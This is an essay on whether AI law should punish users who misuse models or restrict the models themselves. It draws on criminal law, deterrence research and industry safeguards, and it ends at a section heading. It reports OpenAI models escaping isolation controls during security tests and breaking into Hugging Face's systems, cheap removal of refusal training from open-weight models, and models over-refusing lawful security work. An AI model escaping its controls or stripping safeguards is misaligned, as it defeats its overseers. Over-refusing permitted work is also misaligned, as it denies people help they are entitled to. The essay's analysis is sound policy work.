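# Should AI law punish misuse or restrict what models can say and do?

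## What does it mean to punish misuse, and what does it mean to restrict a model?

AI misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. People use AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and image generators, to commit fraud, break into computers, make sexual images of others and plan violence. Governments can respond in two broad ways. Use-based regulation governs what a person does with AI, mainly through criminal offences. A capability restriction limits what a model can do, what it will do on request, or who may use it. An information restriction is narrower. It bars a model from providing particular content, such as weapon instructions, whatever the user's purpose. Some people want the law to catch and punish offenders and leave models alone. Others think that for some harms the law has to restrict the model before anyone commits a crime.

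A single request shows how the approaches differ. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example "what are the most effective ways to hack this network?" Suppose a thief who wants to steal a company's customer records asks a model this question, and so does a security tester the company has hired to find weaknesses first. A good answer would help both equally, so the request is dual-use, meaning it has both lawful and harmful uses.

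A law that punishes misuse lets the model answer both the tester and the burglar. The tester then probes the network with the owner's permission and commits no offence. The burglar enters without permission and, in the United States, can face up to ten years in prison. By then, a court has evidence of what each person did, to whose system, and with whose consent. But the model has already helped the burglar, whom the police still have to identify.

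A law that restricts the model has to work earlier than one that punishes misuse, and with less information. The company running the model has a line of text and perhaps an account name. Even a mild request can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing software or preparing to attack it. The company can refuse both people, answer both, or find out more about who is asking.

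OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has tried vetting users and giving them different levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to a request for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 blocked the request or offered only defensive help, while the version for vetted security workers produced the demonstration. That version refused the next request, which was to try the demonstration on a live system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller and more closely checked group, went ahead. A strict information restriction would deny the answer to security testers as well as attackers.

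The word "intentional" in the definition of misuse excludes accidents, incompetent use and systems that act against their users' wishes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives an example of the last. During internal security tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. "Harm" is harder to define, and Anderljung and Hazell admit that the concept is political. The US government restricted chip exports to China in 2022 partly to prevent what it considers misuse, including domestic surveillance by the Chinese government. Fraud and computer intrusion are easier cases because almost everyone agrees they are wrong.

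### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a "Misuse Chain" in which someone acquires a capability and uses it for a harmful purpose, the harm reaches its victims, and society responds. Each legal tool applies at some point in this chain.

Most of the tools that restrict models belong to the capability stage. First, a developer can remove material from the training data before the model learns from it. OpenAI, for instance, filtered violent and sexual images out of the data for its image generator DALL-E 2 so that the model would be worse at making them. After training, a developer can test the model for dangerous abilities, then withhold it or offer it only through the company's own servers. The developer can also limit who may use the model, and could, for example, check customers against lists of known scammers. Finally, filters can block certain questions or answers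 when someone makes a request.

Controls on physical materials also belong here, even though they don't restrict the model. A design for a poison can't injure anyone until someone makes the poison, so much of the export-control system around the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, limits access to chemicals and their ingredients more than to information about how toxic they are or how to produce them. Governments could also require companies that synthesise chemicals to screen their orders. There is no obvious equivalent for network break-ins, which need little more than a computer and a connection.

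Once the misuse has happened, other people can still limit the harm. A company can repair the flaw before the burglar gets far, email services can catch fraudulent messages, and social media platforms can take down abusive images. Prosecution comes at the response stage, along with rules that shift the cost of a crime onto someone able to prevent the next one. US law lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to spend money on security. (Whether AI companies should stand in a similar position is a separate dispute.)

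Tools late in the chain tend to be more accurate because more of the facts are known by then. A developer writing a filter has to guess at the purposes of millions of strangers, while a prosecutor has a record of what one person did. Anderljung and Hazell support capability restrictions in some cases, but call them "often a blunt tool" and generally prefer later measures where those work. They use the term "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" for the balance between the harm a measure prevents and the lawful use it blocks.

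The early and late tools can also work together. If a provider keeps records of what its model produced and for whom, police with a warrant can trace a fraudulent message to an account. Keeping records changes the provider's service without refusing any requests, and it helps at the response stage. So someone who wants the law to focus on offenders may still have reason to want some duties on providers.

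### How a company restricts a model, and when it cannot

Which of these tools are available depends heavily on where the model runs. A model consists mainly of its parameters, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. With a hosted model, those numbers stay on the provider's servers. Users' questions and the model's answers pass through those servers, so the provider can inspect both. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the numbers, run the model on their own hardware and alter it.

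Providers of hosted models use several layers of control, including refusal training. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how developers train an existing model further on examples of irresponsible requests and suitable replies, or on people's scores of its answers, until it tends to decline such requests. The same training can produce over-refusal, in which the model also declines lawful and harmless requests.

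Filters are separate programs that check the question going into a model or the answer coming out. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes filters that are themselves versions of Claude and that check for particular kinds of violation during a conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to write spam or malicious software, the system can add hidden instructions that steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply.

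Account bans target the person and work over a longer period. Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and looks for patterns across the summaries, because each message in a large influence campaign may look innocent. It can then warn the user or close the account.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much the first two layers can differ in effect. OpenAI tested its models on advanced security requests, such as ways to bypass a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, and only 2.0% when OpenAI switched off the surrounding filters for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do specialised security work better, completed 95.0%. Nearly all of the restriction on these requests therefore lay in the model's training, and OpenAI had to train another model to lift it. The test concentrated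 on the most sensitive work, so the figures do not describe ordinary use. Still, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

Trusted access, which gives vetted users abilities that the public does not get, is the industry's main answer to this problem. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers as of October 2026:

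- Defense Access is open to individuals, who may have to show a government identity document and take a live selfie.
- Red Team Access, for people who attack systems in order to test them, is open only to organisations. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.
- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government.

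Some uses, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system with traffic until it fails), stay off limits in every tier. Similarly, in an earlier version of the programme, from July 2026, Anthropic let vetted users unlock work with legitimate defensive uses, but they could not apply for access to activities such as writing ransomware.

Under these programmes, providers check whether a user has permission before a test begins, while courts usually consider this after a break-in. OpenAI's cyber abuse policy forbids dual-use work "without proper authorization", and criminal law also distinguishes a tester from an intruder by whether the system's owner gave permission. The provider has weaker evidence than a court because it must rely on documents and promises about a test that has not happened yet. Companies have mostly written these rules for themselves. A government that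 restricts capabilities by law would require such measures or set a standard for them.

For an open-weight model almost none of this works, because requests never pass through the provider's servers and there is no account to close. Clifford, writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, noted that users could often disable filters by changing a few lines of code, and cited a study in which researchers spent under $200 to undo the refusal training of several Llama models, which Meta had released for download. A downloaded model still lacks whatever was left out of its training data, at least until someone trains it on that material. Otherwise the developer's main decision is whether to release the model at all. A law requiring every model to have effective filters therefore comes close to regulating whether open-weight models can be released, even though it may sound neutral.

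### Four possible targets of a law

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) distinguish between regulating uses, models and the companies that build the models. Regulating information should be a separate category, because a rule about content can apply regardless of who asks or which model answers.

| Target | What triggers the rule | Applied to the network request |
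|---|---|---|
| The user | A person's act and state of mind | Prosecute the burglar for entering without permission |
| The information | The content of an answer | Bar models from giving break-in instructions to anyone |
| The model's capability | What the model can do, and for whom | Require tests of hacking ability, and reserve the strongest functions for vetted testers |
| The company | The developer's size, spending or conduct | Require large developers to guard their systems and report on their risks |

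Much of the public argument fails to distinguish punishing misuse from restricting a model. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in technology companies, states the best-known position. Perault argues that if someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how manufacturers make hammers. In Perault's view, governments should likewise enforce existing laws on fraud or civil rights against people who break them with AI, and train prosecutors to build the cases.

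"Regulate use, not development" is a view about which activity should carry legal duties, building a model or using one. It does not settle whether the law should regulate information, for example by barring a finished model from giving a stranger the recipe for a nerve agent. A person can accept both positions, either or neither. Someone could oppose every rule on how developers train models and still want that recipe barred. Someone else could want developers to test for dangerous abilities but object strongly to a government list of forbidden answers.

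Actual bills mix these targets. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, a property of the model. The company would have had to write a safety plan. The harms the bill aimed to prevent, such as mass casualties, could result from a user's crime. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, was a use-based bill of a kind Perault would probably not welcome. It would have required developers, distributors, and many businesses using AI to write impact assessments for decisions in areas such as hiring and banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that even posting a job advertisement on social media might have required one. They prefer to regulate based on the company, for example by covering any developer that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. OpenAI has since proposed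 security duties for developers, hosting services, businesses that offer AI products, and users.

### Intent, attempt, conspiracy and aiding

What prosecution can achieve by itself depends on a few ideas from criminal law. The details vary between countries and US states, but the outlines are widely shared.

Many acts are crimes only when done with a certain intent, so prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused meant to do, or at least knew, as well as what the accused did. A burglar and a security tester might run identical commands, but only the burglar means to enter without permission. A question to a chatbot can help prove intent but is rarely enough alone, since novelists and curious teenagers also ask about break-ins.

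An attempt is a crime that fails or is interrupted. As Anderljung and Hazell put it, an incompetent assassin can still face a charge of attempted murder. The accused must have intended the crime and gone far enough towards committing it. The Model Penal Code, a template that has shaped many US state laws, requires a "substantial step", and scouting out the place of the planned crime can qualify. English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". Asking a model a general question would seldom meet either test. Running the model's break-in program against the company's network probably would, even if the program failed.

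Conspiracy law applies at an earlier stage. A conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, and many US laws also require one of them to do something to advance the plan. That act can be lawful, such as renting a server. If two burglars agree to rob the company and one rents the server, the police can arrest both before either has touched the network. Under the usual definition, a person who plans a crime alone with a chatbot has not committed conspiracy, because they have no human partner.

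Under the law of aiding and abetting, someone who knowingly helps another person commit a crime, wanting it to succeed, can be guilty of the crime itself. A friend who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model so that the burglar can rob the company could be guilty in this way if the burglar then commits or attempts the crime. A developer that has never heard of the burglar lacks that knowledge and intent.

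Prosecution can therefore begin before any harm occurs. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers attempts and conspiracies as well as completed break-ins, so police can step in while someone is still working toward the crime. But they have to know about the plan. A burglar who works alone, with a model running on a home computer, has no accomplice who might talk and leaves no record with a provider. The first substantial step toward the theft may also come only minutes before it.

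## Can prosecuting offenders control AI misuse without restricting models?

People who think prosecution is enough usually argue from earlier technologies. Perault points to the early internet, when Congress put no duties on the people who developed TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data, or the rules behind websites and email. Anyone could build with them, and people who used them to break the law were liable. Perault thinks AI already fits this pattern because most laws against harmful conduct apply whatever tool the offender used.

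Howard (2024), who runs the AI research company Answer.AI, objects to California's SB 1047 in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He compares an AI model with a word processor, a calculator and a web browser, and argues that the maker of a model can't guarantee that nobody will do harm with it, any more than the maker of a browser can. If the law held developers liable anyway, he argues, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools.

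*AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a US policy research group, considers a criminal who finds a new way to commit fraud with ChatGPT. It argues that the law should address the criminal's conduct and the resulting harm, not the AI. It adds that no rules could make misuse impossible, and that heavy ones would hold back the AI tools that help catch offenders. The free-speech group FIRE writes in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) that "Fraud is still fraud, whether you use a pen or a keyboard". FIRE worries mainly that rules on models will suppress lawful speech.

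Perault's employer, Andreessen Horowitz, has money at stake. In a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, it wrote that it managed funds with investments in nearly 100 AI development firms. Duties on developers would cost those firms money, while prosecuting fraudsters mostly wouldn't. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, though FIRE reaches much the same conclusion out of concern about speech.

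Prosecution is enough only if existing law covers the ways people misuse AI and the police can find the offenders. The threat of punishment must also deter enough other people, and society must be able to bear whatever harm occurs before the police catch anyone.

### Hammers, cars and explosives

The argument relies heavily on comparing AI with ordinary tools. Howell (2024) gives the example of a car in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*. A carmaker has to take care that a car is safe to drive, but it isn't liable when someone uses the car to carry a bomb into a crowded market. If carmakers were liable, Howell argues, they would only let people have cars under strict contracts, and society would lose owners' useful ideas for using them along with the harmful ones.

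Yet the law does restrict some tools before anyone commits a crime with them. In the United States, people need a federal licence or permit to buy most explosives. Civilians can't buy a machine gun made after May 1986. A laboratory has to register with the government to keep anthrax bacteria, and the FBI vets the staff who will handle them. Somebody who knowingly keeps the bacteria at home without registering commits a crime, even if they don't intend to infect anyone.

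These things differ from hammers because a single use can kill many people and few members of the public have a lawful need for them. By that standard, an AI model as a whole looks much more like a hammer, since most people use it for ordinary work such as writing sales emails. Some of its abilities may be different. Helping someone make a pathogen spread more easily is closer to what the law already controls in advance, even though giving advice is not the same as supplying the pathogen. The hammer argument therefore works well against licensing every model, but it doesn't settle what a legislature should do about one dangerous ability.

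Cars are an awkward example for the other side too. A car needs a number plate and its driver needs a licence, partly so that the police can find whoever misused it. Similarly, a 1994 US law made telephone companies design their networks so that police with a court order could tap calls, and regulators later extended it to broadband providers. Rules like these make offenders easier to catch while leaving law-abiding drivers and callers free to do almost anything. The nearest AI equivalent would be requiring providers to keep records.

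Regulating the "use" of AI can also mean regulating the organizations that deploy it, not just punishing people who misuse it. Howard wants governments to regulate AI in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, where mistakes could do the most damage. *Blenders versus bombs*, another critique of SB 1047, likewise recommends regulating applications rather than technology. Such rules bind hospitals and power companies, which inspectors can visit, but do little to stop fraudsters, who would ignore them. Use-based regulation has to rely mainly on criminal law against people who mean harm.

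### Does existing law cover the conduct?

Prosecuting offenders mostly works for fraud and computer intrusion. FIRE's *AI is new — the laws that govern it don’t have to be* lists attorneys general in California, New Jersey, Oregon and Massachusetts who have issued guidance on how existing state law applies to AI. The Texas attorney general reached settlements under consumer protection law over the misuse of AI products. Utah passed a short statute in 2024 clarifying that a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that the AI made the statement or committed the act. These examples mainly concern businesses that deceive or discriminate, but the principle that people are liable for what they do with AI extends fairly easily to criminals.

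Witnesses at a congressional hearing in July 2025 were less satisfied. In the hearing record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation* (2025), Andrew Bowne, who teaches AI law at George Washington University, agreed that the laws on wire fraud and child sexual abuse material reach many AI-enabled crimes, but saw "several significant gaps". Bowne said criminal liability is unclear or absent when an AI system commits the criminal act autonomously, when AI-enabled crime crosses borders, and when algorithms manipulate a market. With an autonomous system, perhaps nobody had the intent that the offence requires.

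Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that dozens of states had passed laws on AI-generated sexual images of real people, often by amending older statutes to clearly cover them. The older laws did leave gaps, or at least doubts, but the states filled them with rules about what people do with the images. A missing offence is a reason to write one, and FIRE accepts narrow new laws where a gap really exists, but restricting the model requires some further argument.

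### How often do the police find the offender?

The case for relying on prosecution is much weaker here. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the public made 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of about $893 million. These made up 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Scammers used chatbots to hold thousands of different-looking conversations at once, and they used generated videos of celebrities and executives to recommend fake opportunities.

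The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference arises because investment scams, which cause large losses, make up a larger share of the AI-related complaints. Among investment complaints alone, the gap is proportionally smaller, with an average loss of about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,500 overall. Even this gap doesn't prove that AI made the scams more profitable, since victims who lose more may investigate more closely and discover that AI was used.

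All of these figures are probably too low. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise AI was involved, and AARP, the American organisation for older people, notes that victims often don't report fraud. The trend is also hard to measure. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency for police forces and banks, told the House committee that AI-enabled scams had risen 456% in a year. That number came from the company's public reporting site, so it partly depends on who knows about the site and what they recognise as AI.

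Arrests are few compared with complaints. Scam call centres, whose staff pose as technical support or government officials, led to more than 80,000 complaints and losses above $2.9 billion in 2025. That year the FBI helped police in India make about 175 arrests in 13 joint operations, or about one arrest for every 450 complaints. This isn't a true detection rate, because many of the call centres may be in other countries and one arrest can cover many crimes. In December 2025, for example, Indian police raided a call centre in Noida and arrested six people they accused of cheating more than 600 Americans.

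Police in England and Wales charged or summonsed a suspect in 7.3% of offences against individuals and organisations, such as theft and assault, in the year to March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). They closed 40.9% of cases without identifying a suspect. The charge rate will rise a little because some investigations were still open.

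The bulletin leaves out fraud and computer misuse, the two categories that matter most here, because the police were moving to a new reporting system. The rate for online fraud is probably below average, since the offender may be in another country. Still, the general rate fell from 11.1% in 2016 to 4.6% in 2022 and then recovered, so enforcement can improve as well as decline.

In the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*, police charged or summonsed someone for 29.2% of weapons possession offences, against 6.3% of offences with a victim. Police usually record a possession offence because they have just found a person with a weapon, so the figures leave out people whose weapons they never find. The higher rate is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for laws that act early, like the ones on explosives. A law against possessing a dangerous AI model would likewise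 miss models on home computers that police never find.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated more fraud in the year to March 2025 than in any year since its crime survey began counting it in 2017. Bank and credit account fraud stayed at about its 2017 level, while the other kinds together rose 88%, from 910,000 incidents to 1.7 million. But ONS also finds that computer misuse, which AI should make easier, has generally declined since 2017. AI alone can't explain both trends, and neither is good evidence about what prosecution achieves.

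AI can also hinder the search for suspects. Zara Perumal, whose company Overwatch Data tracks online crime, told the House committee how a criminal can generate a photograph of a person who doesn't exist, put it on a convincing identity card, and swap faces on a video call to pass a company's checks. The criminal can then use an account in a false name to commit another offence.

But some of the new evidence helps the police. About 74% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures involved cryptocurrency, and many cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger. Redbord testified that investigators can often connect an anonymous wallet to a real person or group, though his employer, TRM Labs, sells the software for doing this and so has an interest in that conclusion. Identifying a suspect is also useful only if some police force can reach them.

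### What makes punishment deter?

Police don't have to catch every offender if the fear of being caught deters most people. In the standard model, set out by the economist Gary Becker in 1968, a would-be offender compares the gain from a crime with the expected sanction, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity.

Suppose a fraudster expects to make $20,000 from a scam, close to the average loss in the FBI's complaints. There is a 1% chance of punishment, and the punishment would be as bad for the fraudster as losing $500,000. The expected sanction is 0.01 × $500,000, or $5,000, so the scam is worth trying. A government could bring the expected sanction up to $20,000 in two ways. It could quadruple the punishment to the equivalent of $2 million, or it could quadruple the chance of punishment to 4%. In this simple version they work equally well, and the harsher punishment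 is usually cheaper to provide. (Fines stop working once they exceed what the offender owns, so very severe punishment generally means prison.)

Durlauf and Nagin, an economist and a criminologist, compare policies with the same expected sentence, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by the length of the sentence. The best combination of probability and length depends on whether offenders respond to the two equally, and the evidence suggests they don't.

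Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews that evidence and concludes that what deters people is the certainty of being caught, much more than the severity of what follows. Nagin relies especially on five studies:

- In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors took gun crimes by people with previous felony convictions to federal court, where sentences were much longer. Compared with similar cities, Richmond saw no apparent deterrent effect.
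- In Florida, offenders face much tougher punishment from their 18th birthday. Researchers looked for a sudden drop in offending at that age and found a change too small to distinguish from zero.
- A national survey of young men found that they thought jail more likely once they reached the age of adult punishment, by about five percentage points. The survey gave no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.
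- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction. The extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crime was worth.
- In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the near-certain prospect of even a short time in jail persuaded many people to pay.

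Together these suggest that punishment has to be unpleasant and likely, but that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence. One explanation is that people care less about the distant future. Suppose an offender gives each year in prison 20% less weight than the year before. A five-year sentence then counts as much as 3.4 years at full weight, and a ten-year sentence as much as 4.5. Doubling the sentence increases the expected punishment by only a third, while doubling the chance of punishment doubles it. Nagin also mentions the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of standing, which can begin with an arrest, whatever the sentence.

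Other reviewers broadly agree. Tyler (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. *Five Things About Deterrence*, from the US Justice Department's research arm, NIJ, also rates the chance of being caught as a far stronger deterrent than the punishment. But it draws on an earlier essay by Nagin, so it adds little independent support.

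None of the five studies concerned online crime. Nagin advises hiring more police and placing them where crime is common, but there is nowhere to post an officer to stop a scam run from another continent. The lesson that probably applies online is to spend money on finding offenders.

AI may shift the calculation in the offender's favour. Redbord warned the House committee that the cost of launching one more scam is approaching zero. If a chatbot lets the fraudster in the example run ten scams for the effort of one, his gain rises to $200,000. The expected sanction also rises, because ten victims are more likely than one to lead police to him, and US federal sentencing guidelines recommend more prison time for larger total losses. But the expected sanction would have to rise fortyfold, from $5,000 to $200,000, to match the gain.

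### Longer sentences for using AI

The US Justice Department has nonetheless turned to more severe punishment. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then its second-in-command, announced that prosecutors could seek longer sentences when someone used AI to commit a crime. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Stiffer Penalties for Crimes Committed with the Use of AI* (2024) quotes her as saying, "Like a firearm, AI can also enhance the danger of a crime." Richmond's discouraging experience with its policy on gun crime is therefore about the closest precedent in Nagin's review.

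Federal sentencing guidelines had no provision for AI at the time. Crowell & Moring explain that prosecutors could try existing provisions, such as the increases for fraud by "sophisticated means" and for offenders who use a special skill that the general public lacks. The special-skill increase fits AI misuse poorly, because someone who asks a chatbot to write malicious code may have no special skill. Bowne complained to the House committee that AI lets people with no technical background commit cybercrime.

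Bowne still recommended longer sentences where AI increases the scale of the harm or makes the crime harder to investigate. Becker's formula partly supports the second reason, since a harsher penalty can make up for a lower chance of punishment. In November 2025 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI. If Nagin is right, the bill would deter less fraud than its name suggests. Longer sentences might be justified for other reasons, such as that a crime with a thousand victims deserves more punishment than a crime with one. But courts can already consider the number of victims when they set a sentence. And as AI becomes part of ordinary email and office software, a penalty increase for using it will apply to almost every fraud and will no longer single out the worst ones.

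### Offenders abroad

The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to organised criminals in Southeast Asia. Their workers are often victims of human trafficking who run the scams under threat. The prospect of an American prison sentence does little to deter them, because they face more immediate punishment if they refuse. Prosecutors need to deter the bosses instead. A US task force is pursuing leaders in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, but it needs help from governments there. The joint operations in India show that such help can produce arrests, but only as fast as the local police are willing to work. Europe also relies on local police, because Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinates investigations across borders but national forces have to make the arrests.

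Sometimes a foreign government is behind the crime. North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of workers abroad to get remote IT jobs at American and other companies under false identities, and their wages help pay for its weapons programme. Some have also stolen company data. Prosecutors cannot expect North Korea to extradite them.

Prosecutors can still reach accomplices in their own country. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to more than eight years in prison for helping North Korean workers pose as Americans, partly by keeping their employers' laptops in her house. The task force on Southeast Asian scams is also trying to cut off the American internet services and social media accounts that the scammers depend on. This moves partway from punishing offenders to denying them tools, although it targets particular criminals rather than all customers.

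### What providers' records add

Providers of hosted models can improve the odds of catching an offender, because they may hold a record of the plans in the offender's own words. A provider that notices a suspicious account can search for others that share its payment details or habits, close them all, and tell the police. Police who already have a suspect may also get a warrant for that person's conversations.

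OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two covert political campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed. One was a Russian campaign in Latin America that mainly sought to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It ran a supposed research organisation called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently had no idea they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published was their own research rather than AI-generated text. The other campaign came from Iran and used seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

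OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the operators got round this with VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that they used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with it. Training the model to refuse requests for propaganda would therefore have made little difference to much of this work. The reports to the boss, on the other hand, described the operation from the inside. As Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, explains, they shed light on campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. (People writing to a superior have reasons to exaggerate, so the reports are better evidence of who was involved than of how well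 the campaigns worked.)

This is a strong example for advocates of use-based regulation, because a restriction on who could use the model failed, and records of what people did with it exposed them. OpenAI gave information on both cases to the authorities. But OpenAI itself could only close accounts, and operators in Russia or Iran have little reason to fear arrest by the countries they targeted.

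Records are more useful when the authorities can arrest the suspect. In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal prosecutors charged a second man with supplying him with ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient that can also be used as an explosive. Their complaint cited records from an AI chat application, which showed that the bomber had asked how to make powerful explosions with ammonium nitrate and fuel. The records helped investigators reconstruct the plan, but the second man died in custody before trial, so no jury considered them.

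The same records would have been far more useful a week earlier, but warning the police in time is difficult. The provider would have to monitor conversations as they happen, which reduces everyone else's privacy, and distinguish a bomber from a chemistry student. If it closes the account without telling anyone, the person can open another one with a competitor. The provider can't do any of this when someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer.

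### The harm before the arrest

How much this matters depends on the crime. Fraud victims can sometimes get their money back. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 cases and stopped $679 million of $1.16 billion, or 58%. In another programme, agents look for people who are being caught in cryptocurrency scams and warn them. They reached 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom had not known they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved victims about $226 million.

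These measures don't restrict any model or depend on catching the criminal, so they strengthen the case for leaving models alone where the harm is financial. But the frozen money equalled only about 3% of all losses reported to the centre that year, and a victim who notices too late will usually find the account empty.

Nobody can freeze or reverse the effects of a bomb. The threat of prison also failed to deter the Palm Springs bomber, who died in the attack. A person who expects to die in an attack sees almost no chance of being punished, so even a long sentence adds little deterrence.

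## When is it better to restrict a capability in advance than to punish afterwards?

Steven Shavell (1984), an economist at Harvard Law School, compared lawsuits after accidents with safety rules that apply before them in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. In his analysis, the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, how likely that person is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) extended the comparison to criminal law and court injunctions. Neither paper is about AI, but the same considerations apply to its misuse.

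### When prevention beats punishment

Shavell (2003) explains the theory with everyday examples in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*. A town can fence off a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. An inspector can fine a hotel for having no sprinklers, even if it never catches fire. Or the law can penalise whoever causes harm after it occurs.

A legal duty to filter an AI model's answers combines two kinds of restriction. The filter is a barrier to the user, like a fence, and the government can fine a developer that runs its model without one, much as it can fine a building owner who fails to install required sprinklers. Much of the duty's appeal is that the developer has an office and a bank account, while a user planning a crime may be somewhere no court can reach.

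Whether early action makes sense depends first on knowledge. If the state can't tell which of the people carrying guns will threaten somebody, Shavell suggests, it may do best to let them carry guns and punish those who brandish them. But if the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and farmers don't, the threat of punishment won't make them stop using it, so the state may have to ban it or warn them. AI misuse is usually more like the gun. The user knows the purpose of a request, and the provider and the government don't. (A warning doesn't help much either, since telling a would-be poisoner which chemical is dangerous may be a favour.)

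The penalty also has to be large enough to deter people. Suppose someone can earn $50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the law makes people pay only when harm occurs, it deters only those with at least $500 to lose, because a 10% chance of losing $500 is an average loss of $50. If the law reliably fines the act itself, it can deter someone who has just $50. Shavell uses this reasoning to explain why criminal law punishes attempts and the carrying of some concealed weapons.

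As in Becker's model, the penalty has to be even larger when the offender is likely to escape. Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, give the standard formula in a survey on FindLaw, a legal information site. The best fine is the harm divided by the probability of catching the offender. For $1,000 of harm and a 25% chance of catching the offender, the fine is $4,000. For a $40,000 AI-assisted fraud and a 1% chance, it would be $4 million, which few fraudsters have. Prison can add to the penalty when a fine falls short, but it is expensive, and few legal systems impose much more than a life sentence.

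An offender can therefore escape adequate punishment either because the police can't find him or because nothing a court could do to him would match the harm. The US Department of Transportation values the prevention of one death at more than $10 million. On that basis, an attack that killed a thousand people would call for a fine above $10 billion even if the police were certain to catch the attacker.

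The choice also depends on what each system costs to run. A fence around a reservoir is cheaper than guards who watch for polluters. But Shavell points out that putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be absurdly expensive, so the law penalises bad drivers instead. An AI filter that reads every message is much like an officer in every car, but it costs very little to run. The main drawback is that users are refused some lawful answers and lose some privacy.

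Shavell thinks governments should regulate only some of what punishment fails to deter. Fire rules mostly require things that are clearly worthwhile and easy to check, such as sprinklers, and don't cover details like how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. He would even replace some existing regulation with fines for actual harm, because regulators often can't know enough to regulate well. By the same reasoning, a duty to block instructions for making nerve agents is easier to justify than a duty to refuse anything that might help a fraudster, because it is more clearly worthwhile and easier to check.

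*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that combining regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. Regulation alone gets the level of risk wrong because regulators lack information, and liability alone gets it wrong because some people escape it or can't pay. This is theory rather than measurement, and Shavell calls much of the 2003 discussion "frankly conjectural". It indicates which approach each consideration favors, but not how strongly.

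### A romance scam and a mass-casualty attack

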